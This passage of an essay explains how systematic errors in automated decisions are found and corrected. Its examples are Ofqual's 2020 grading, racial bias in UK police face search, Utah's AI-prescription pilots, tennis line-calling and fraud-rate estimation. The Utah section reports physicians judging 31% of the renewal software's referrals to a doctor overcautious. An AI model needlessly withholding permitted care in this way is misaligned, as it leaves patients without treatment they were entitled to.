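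Ofqual's method relied on teachers ranking pupils more accurately than they predict grades, which earlier research supported. But even a correct ranking doesn't show how far apart pupils are. Baseball's cameras measure the pitch in dispute, whereas Ofqual had no exam result for any of these pupils, so it could estimate how generous a school's grades were overall but couldn't tell which pupils had benefited.

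Past results were also too unreliable for predicting grades in small classes, so the smallest classes kept their teachers' grades and slightly larger ones got a mixture of teachers' grades and grades based on past results. In music, where most classes were small, the share of grades at A or above was 17.5 percentage points higher than Ofqual had predicted from pupils' earlier exams, compared with 0.4 points higher in mathematics.

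This exception favoured some types of school. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that the share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points on 2019 at private schools, but by 0.2 at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual attributes such differences mainly to the number of small classes. The correction had removed much of the effect of teachers' generous grading in large classes, but not in small ones.

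Ofqual had tested the method on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade, excluding the smallest classes and assuming that the rankings were correct. Ofqual called the remaining errors "unbiased", and its later checks found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against disadvantaged groups. According to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), the adjustments were also similar in size across socio-economic groups. An individual pupil could still lose a university place because of an error, even if the errors cancelled out across the country.

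The method lowered 39.1% of A-level grades and raised 2.2% in the results published on 13 August. About 26,000 results changed by two or more grades. Nearly two-thirds of A-level students had at least one grade lowered and none raised. Many of the lowered grades may have been closer to what the pupils would have achieved, but without exams nobody can tell how many were wrong.

Pupils could not easily get mistakes corrected. A House of Commons committee later pointed out that on 15 August Ofqual published criteria for appeals based on mock exams and then withdrew them. PoliticsHome's *Downgraded A-level and GCSE results ditched as Gavin Williamson U-turns* quotes Williamson, the education secretary, as saying that some students should have received much better grades. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised on 17 August and announced that every pupil would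 get the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

This restored the teachers' grade in 97.8% of A-level entries and kept the calculated grade in the 2.2% where it was higher, so the final results were slightly more generous than the teachers' grades. The share of grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, and most pupils with strict teachers were again at a disadvantage compared with pupils with generous ones.

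## Finding and correcting a systematic error

People have to find a systematic error before they can correct it or decide to keep it. UK police had run face searches on their national database for about ten years before an independent test showed how much the software's error rates differed between groups.

In such a search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone. The software compares it with custody photographs, which police take of people they detain, and returns the photographs whose similarity score is above a threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 19 million custody photographs and about 25,000 searches a month.

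### The face-search test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory had about ten photographs of each of 401 volunteers and knew their identities, which police usually don't know when they run a search. It searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. In some searches, the collection included a photograph of the volunteer that the software should have found. In the others, the collection had no photograph of the volunteer, so any match was a false positive.

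| Threshold | Correct matches, all volunteers | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

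At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a wrong person in 0.04% of searches for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate for white volunteers amounts to about one search in 1,600, so the exact ratio between the groups is uncertain, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

A false positive mainly harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns, because police may then treat that person as a possible suspect. Most of the wrongly returned photographs showed someone of the same group as the person in the search picture, so mistakes in searches for Black women mostly put other Black women at risk.

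At a threshold of 0.9, the false positives disappeared, but the software missed more people who were in the collection, at rates that differed by race. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers.

Whether a higher threshold makes the system fairer depends on whether fairness is measured by the ratio of the groups' false positive rates or by the difference between them. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the rate from 71.6% to 9.9% for Black women and from 14.9% to 0.1% for white women. The ratio rose from about five to about a hundred, but the difference shrank from 57 percentage points to 10.

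The figures also suggest that the error lies in the scores. At a threshold of 0.75, the false positive rate for White women was 3.2%, and by interpolation the rate for Black women falls to that level at a threshold of about 0.83. The rate for White women at 0.70 matches the rate for Black women at about 0.78 or 0.79. In both cases, the highest score for a wrong person seems to be about 0.08 higher in searches for Black women. Moving the threshold changes which errors occur and how many, but it doesn't change those scores or whatever causes them.

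### Why police reversed the change

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jones (2026) said that the Home Office saw the first findings in March 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the findings that September, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change within weeks. Its lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the council did so "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm".

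The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many good leads the police lost, because a count of leads includes wrong matches as well as right ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and a poor CCTV picture may get a low score even when compared with the right person. The lost matches could have been mostly right or mostly wrong. Forces could have found out by following up a random sample of them.

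Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using in late 2025. However, the Home Office states that at the operational setting the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person was in the collection. At a threshold of 0.85 the rate was only 97.4%, so police were probably using about 0.8 or lower. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the test collection, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike at the same threshold.

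The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before it commented publicly in December 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called the delay disappointing because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The government relied on people to catch the false matches. A trained operator compares the photographs, an investigator reviews the result, and police are supposed to find other evidence before they act. In November 2026 the policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, published a report on how well this worked. Its press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, states that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match.

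Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* adds that investigators did not always do so before taking action. It also describes a Home Office survey of 779 database users, in which about a third were wrong or unsure whether a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence, which it does not. The inspectorate confirmed that the higher threshold had reduced both false positives and successful matches.

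Another safeguard was largely missing. Each force has to audit 1% of its face-search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the inspectorate's figures:

- Two forces had audited the correct number of records, and ten had audited more.
- Seven had not appointed an auditor.
- Two had auditors who could not access the database.
- Twenty-two had sent no return or an incomplete one.

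These add up to 43, the number of police forces in England and Wales, so only 12 had met the requirement.

### Checking decisions that nobody doubts

To find a systematic error, an organisation has to compare its decisions with a reference standard that doesn't share the error. The laboratory's reference standard was its knowledge of who the volunteers were. A benefits agency could ask investigators to establish the facts of a claim from scratch, for example by telephoning the employer, without telling them what the software had decided. The agency also has to include in its audit sample high-confidence decisions that were neither appealed nor deferred to a person.

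A purely random sample would consist mostly of easy cases, so the agency can check difficult ones at a higher rate and adjust for this afterwards. Suppose software makes 9,000 confident decisions and 1,000 close ones, and investigators check 300 of each. They find 6 mistakes among the confident decisions (2%) and 60 among the close ones (20%). Applying these rates to all 10,000 decisions gives 180 mistakes among the confident ones and 200 among the close ones, so the true error rate is about 3.8%. Without this adjustment, the rate would appear to be 11% (66 mistakes in 600 checks). Nearly half the mistakes are in the confident decisions, which the software would never have passed to a person.

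Small samples easily miss rare errors. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that 100 checked decisions contain no mistakes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The audit rule given earlier therefore requires 299 decisions with no mistakes.

An audit's chance of finding a problem depends on the number of cases checked, and hardly at all on the share they make up. Some police forces make fewer than 1,000 face searches a year, so a 1% audit covers at most ten. If 1% of their searches led to unjustified action, an audit of ten records would miss the problem 90% of the time. A force with 25,000 searches would check 250 records and miss it only 8% of the time. Small forces could pool their audits or check a larger share.

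Breaking the results down by group requires many more checks. If a group makes up a tenth of all cases, a random sample of 299 will contain about 30 of that group's cases. Even if the software gets 5% of the group's cases wrong, about one sample in five will include none of those errors. The agency would have to check about 760 decisions in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 3%.

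Several checks on the same person also provide less evidence than the same number of checks on different people. The face test used about 590 photographs of 60 Black women, but if one photograph of a woman produced a false match, her others probably did too. The laboratory reported a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for the 9.9% false positive rate, about twice what it would have been for 590 independent searches.

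The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) recommends that every police force routinely test for bias, whether it comes from the technology's design, its training data or the choice of people on a watchlist. These tests usually compare groups chosen in advance, such as sexes and ethnic groups, so they can miss errors that affect other groups, like people with irregular incomes or double-barrelled surnames. Investigators can look for features that the mistakes share, but the mistakes in any short list will share some features by chance, so investigators should confirm a suspected pattern on a fresh sample.

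### Utah's checks on AI prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which software prescribes acne creams and gels without a doctor writing the prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes checks in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
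2. For the next 400, the software sends out the prescription and a physician reviews it later.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports that the final check happens weekly and that the app refers patients to a physician if its confidence in a recommendation is low.

If 1% of the prescriptions are wrong, there is a 37% chance that the first stage will reveal no mistake. After all 500 reviews, that chance is below 1%. In the third stage, the chance depends on how many patients use the app. With 200 prescriptions a month, physicians might check only 20, and at an error rate of 1% they would find no mistake in 82% of months. Over a year they would check 240, and the chance of finding no mistake would fall to 9%.

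This plan may be cautious enough for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be much riskier for a drug that could seriously injure someone before sampling revealed a mistake.

Reviewers could also see the mistakes a systematic error causes without recognising the pattern. Suppose the app wrongly assesses one in five patients with dark skin, who make up 5% of its users, and makes no other mistakes. Reviewers could expect five mistakes among the first 500 patients, and that 1% error rate might seem acceptable unless somebody sorted the mistakes by skin tone.

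The reviews also need a good reference standard. Nolla says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. But if a photograph doesn't show a problem, a doctor looking at it may make the same mistake as the software. Dermatologists could examine some patients in person, without knowing what the app had chosen.

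Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the company must also tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours. These reports are more independent because they depend on what happened to the patient's skin, but they would still leave out cases where a cream had no effect.

An earlier Utah pilot uses software from another company, Doctronic, to renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. Restarting the count for each class is sensible because the software could be reliable for one kind of drug and consistently wrong about another.

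Physicians in that pilot also checked the cases that the software had declined to renew. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that they agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals to a doctor overcautious, which a check of the renewals alone would have missed.

### Ten bounces near the line

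The International Tennis Federation's old test of line-calling systems had a similar shortage of useful cases. The federation told Collins and Evans in 2008 that the test used a hundred or so bounces, of which only about ten landed close to the line. A system that called one in ten close balls wrongly would make no wrong calls on ten of them 35% of the time. Even a wrong call would not necessarily have failed the system. In one of the federation's examples, a system could measure a ball that was 4 mm out as 2 mm in and still pass.

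The distances were more informative than the calls. A ball that lands 40 mm inside the line will almost never produce a wrong call, but its measured distance can still show that the system reads 5 mm too far in. Individual errors have a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, so the average error over 100 bounces has a standard error of only 0.45 mm, and an offset of 1.5 mm would usually be detectable.

However, the federation's rules ignored the direction of the errors. Keeping the plus and minus signs would have exposed such an offset without any extra bounces. An offset on only one line would still be harder to find, because with ten bounces on that line the standard error is 1.4 mm, and a 2 mm offset could easily be mistaken for random error.

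Match records contain many more close balls, but they lack a reference standard. Collins and Evans cite an analysis by Mather of 1,380 challenges, of which about 13%, or roughly 180, involved balls that Hawk-Eye placed within 5 mm of the line. Mather treated Hawk-Eye's measurement as correct even for these, so his analysis could show how often people were wrong but not how often Hawk-Eye was.

### Removing the error

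If a system has a constant offset, its operators can subtract it. Suppose tests show that a tracking system reads an estimated 5 mm too far in, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.45 mm. Subtracting 5 mm from every reading would remove nearly all the systematic error. The remaining uncertainty about the offset would raise the standard deviation of the error only from 4.50 mm to 4.52 mm.

A single correction fails if the offset varies. If the system read fast balls 8 mm too far in and slow balls 2 mm too far in, subtracting 5 mm would leave fast balls 3 mm too far in and put slow ones 3 mm too far out. The operators could measure the offset separately at each speed. Better still, they could find and fix the cause, such as a misplaced line in the computer's model. Either way, they should test the corrected system on new bounces.

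Subtracting a single number rarely corrects a bias that software has learned from past decisions. The agency can instead have investigators decide a sample of the training cases again, replace the wrong labels and retrain the software. If investigators recheck only refused claims from self-employed people, they can only change refusals to payments, and the software may learn a new bias in the opposite direction. So they also have to recheck claims that the agency paid. Some of the relabelled cases have to be kept out of training to test the retrained software.

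Better labels don't help if the software's inputs lack the necessary information. If a camera can't capture the details that distinguish two faces, labeling both people correctly in the training data won't make those details visible.

The Home Office chose to replace its face-search software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of the new software on the same volunteers. At thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 (on a different scale from the old software's), the new software found every volunteer who was in the collection and returned nobody by mistake. Differences between groups appeared only outside that range. At a much higher threshold, for example, the software found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black volunteers.

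This is an improvement, because the scores for the right and wrong person no longer overlapped. But a perfect result on 60 Black women leaves some doubt, because if 5% of Black women would trigger a false match, a test of 60 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. The volunteers' photographs were also clearer than much CCTV footage, and the collection was far smaller than the national database. Police were still trialling new software in November 2026, and they will need to audit it in use.

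### A separate threshold for each group

An organisation that can't replace its software could use a different threshold for each group. A threshold of 0.75 for white women and about 0.83 for Black women would give both groups a false positive rate of about 3%, based on interpolation between the laboratory's figures for the old software. The software would still find nearly 99% of the women in each group who were in the collection.

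Stricter thresholds can't make the groups equal in both false positives and missed matches. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for white women was 0.1%, and the software found 98.6% of the white women who were in the collection. To match that false positive rate, police would have to set the threshold for Black women somewhere between 0.85 and 0.9. The software found 98.0% of the Black women in the collection at 0.85 but only 90.1% at 0.9, so making false positive rates equal would probably mean missing a larger share of Black women than of white women.

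Using a separate threshold for each group also has practical problems. Police would have to decide which group an unknown person belongs to, perhaps from a blurred picture, and if they guessed wrong, they would apply the wrong threshold. Many people don't fit into one group. The laboratory included 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity in its test but reported no separate error rates for them.

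The law may also prevent the use of different thresholds for different groups. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. In Britain, an organisation generally can't justify treating someone less favourably because of race, even if it has a good aim. Police could argue that a threshold that corrects a measurement error doesn't treat anyone less favourably, but a court might disagree.

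In the face test, a score of 0.8 was far more likely to come from a wrong match in a search for a Black woman than in one for a white woman. Separate thresholds would make the strength of the evidence more similar for the two groups. Many people object on principle that the same score should lead to the same treatment, which is persuasive when the score means the same thing for everyone. If fraud software is well calibrated in every group, for example, a lower threshold for one group would mean acting against its members on weaker evidence.

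Separate thresholds would still leave the cause of the error in place, and police would have to measure every threshold again after each software update. They are therefore best used as a temporary measure, where the law allows them and the group is known.

### Correcting a total

Sometimes an agency needs an accurate total more than it needs to correct each decision. For example, it may want to know how much fraud there is so it can set a budget. The share of claims its software flags is a poor estimate, because it includes honest claims and leaves out the fraud the software missed.

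Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let *π* be the true share of fraudulent claims, *Se* the sensitivity (the share of fraudulent claims that the software flags) and *Sp* the specificity (the share of honest claims that it leaves alone). The share it flags, *f*, is then:

*f* = *π* × *Se* + (1 − *π*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *π* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

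*π* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose the software flags 12% of claims as fraudulent, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of fraudulent claims is then 0.07/0.85, or about 8.2%. Out of 10,000 claims, about 824 are fraudulent. The software flags 741 of them and 459 honest claims, which makes 1,200 flags.

The estimate depends heavily on the error rates. If the specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, it would fall to 6.0%. An agency that took these rates from a supplier's brochure, or from a population with different kinds of claims, could get the total badly wrong.

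*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by measuring the software's error on the agency's own cases. The agency starts with the software's average answer for all its claims. It then takes a random audit sample, calculates the average difference between the true answers and the software's answers, and adds that difference to the first figure:

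estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (truth − prediction) in the audit sample

Suppose investigators check 500 of the 10,000 claims at random. They find 23 honest claims the software flagged and 4 fraudulent ones it missed. The average difference is (4 − 23)/500, or −3.8 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 12% to 8.2%.

The agency could instead ignore the software and count the fraudulent claims in the sample. There would be 41, which is also 8.2%. Using the predictions reduces the 95% margin of error from about 2.4 percentage points to about 2.0. To get the smaller margin by counting alone, the agency would have to check about 720 claims. The gain is larger when the software is more accurate, but with very poor software the basic method can be less precise than counting. If the investigators share the software's error, the corrected total will also contain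 it.

Neither method corrects individual decisions. The agency in the example can subtract 3.8 percentage points from its overall fraud rate, but it still doesn't know which of its 1,200 flags are the roughly 459 wrong ones. If it stopped payment on every flagged claim and published the corrected rate of 8.2%, the rate would be accurate, but about 459 honest people would still go unpaid.

### Appeals and reopened decisions

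The remedy for people harmed by an error should fit the kind of error. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 200 of them are wrong. If the mistakes are random, finding one does little to help locate the others, and the agency would have to recheck nearly every file to find them all. The people affected are often best placed to notice a mistake, so it makes sense to let them appeal, provided that they get a clear explanation, an easy procedure and a new decision from someone else.

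Now suppose all 200 mistakes happened because the software ignored the second page of a form that 250 people used. The agency could find every mistake by rechecking 250 files. If it waited for appeals and only one in ten of the people affected came forward, it would correct 20 decisions and leave 180 wrong, much as happened with Robodebt. Once an agency knows about a systematic error, it should reopen every decision the error may have affected, whether or not anyone has complained.

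Appeals can help reveal a systematic error. If a group accounts for 10% of decisions and successful appeals are a random selection of those decisions, the chance that 12 or more of 30 successful appeals come from that group is below one in 10,000. The selection may not be random, but a count that high is a good reason to audit a sample of the group's decisions.

Reopening then takes four steps:

1. The agency stops using the faulty method.
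2. It identifies the conditions that produced the error and lists every decision made under them.
3. It decides those cases again by a sound method, without requiring people to apply or to prove the agency wrong.
4. It compensates those it wronged and corrects any records it has passed to others.

The agency can take the second step only if it has kept the input, the software version, the threshold, the score and the action that followed for each decision. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, cites the inspectorate's finding that police forces were not recording how they used face search technology.

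With good records, police could list the searches in which a returned photograph scored between the lower and higher thresholds, and find out what officers did next. A fingerprint that independently identified the same person would support the original decision. A witness who picked out the suspect after seeing the matched photograph would be weaker support, because the match might have influenced their choice.

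Appeals are a poor substitute here, because someone whom police question and release may never learn that software suggested their name. Wilding and Boffey write that, by November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but that nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match. Jones told Parliament that the government had asked the inspectorate to look at whether the bias had affected anyone. Biometric Update reports that the inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

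Reopening past decisions can be expensive and can upset people who have relied on them. An agency whose error led it to overpay some claimants can correct future payments, but demanding back years of overpayments could do more harm than the original mistake. Some decisions cannot be made again. If a tennis tournament discovered after the final that its model of the court had been off by 5 mm throughout the event, it could correct the model and publish the error, but it could not fairly replay the matches, because a different call on one point would have changed everything that followed.
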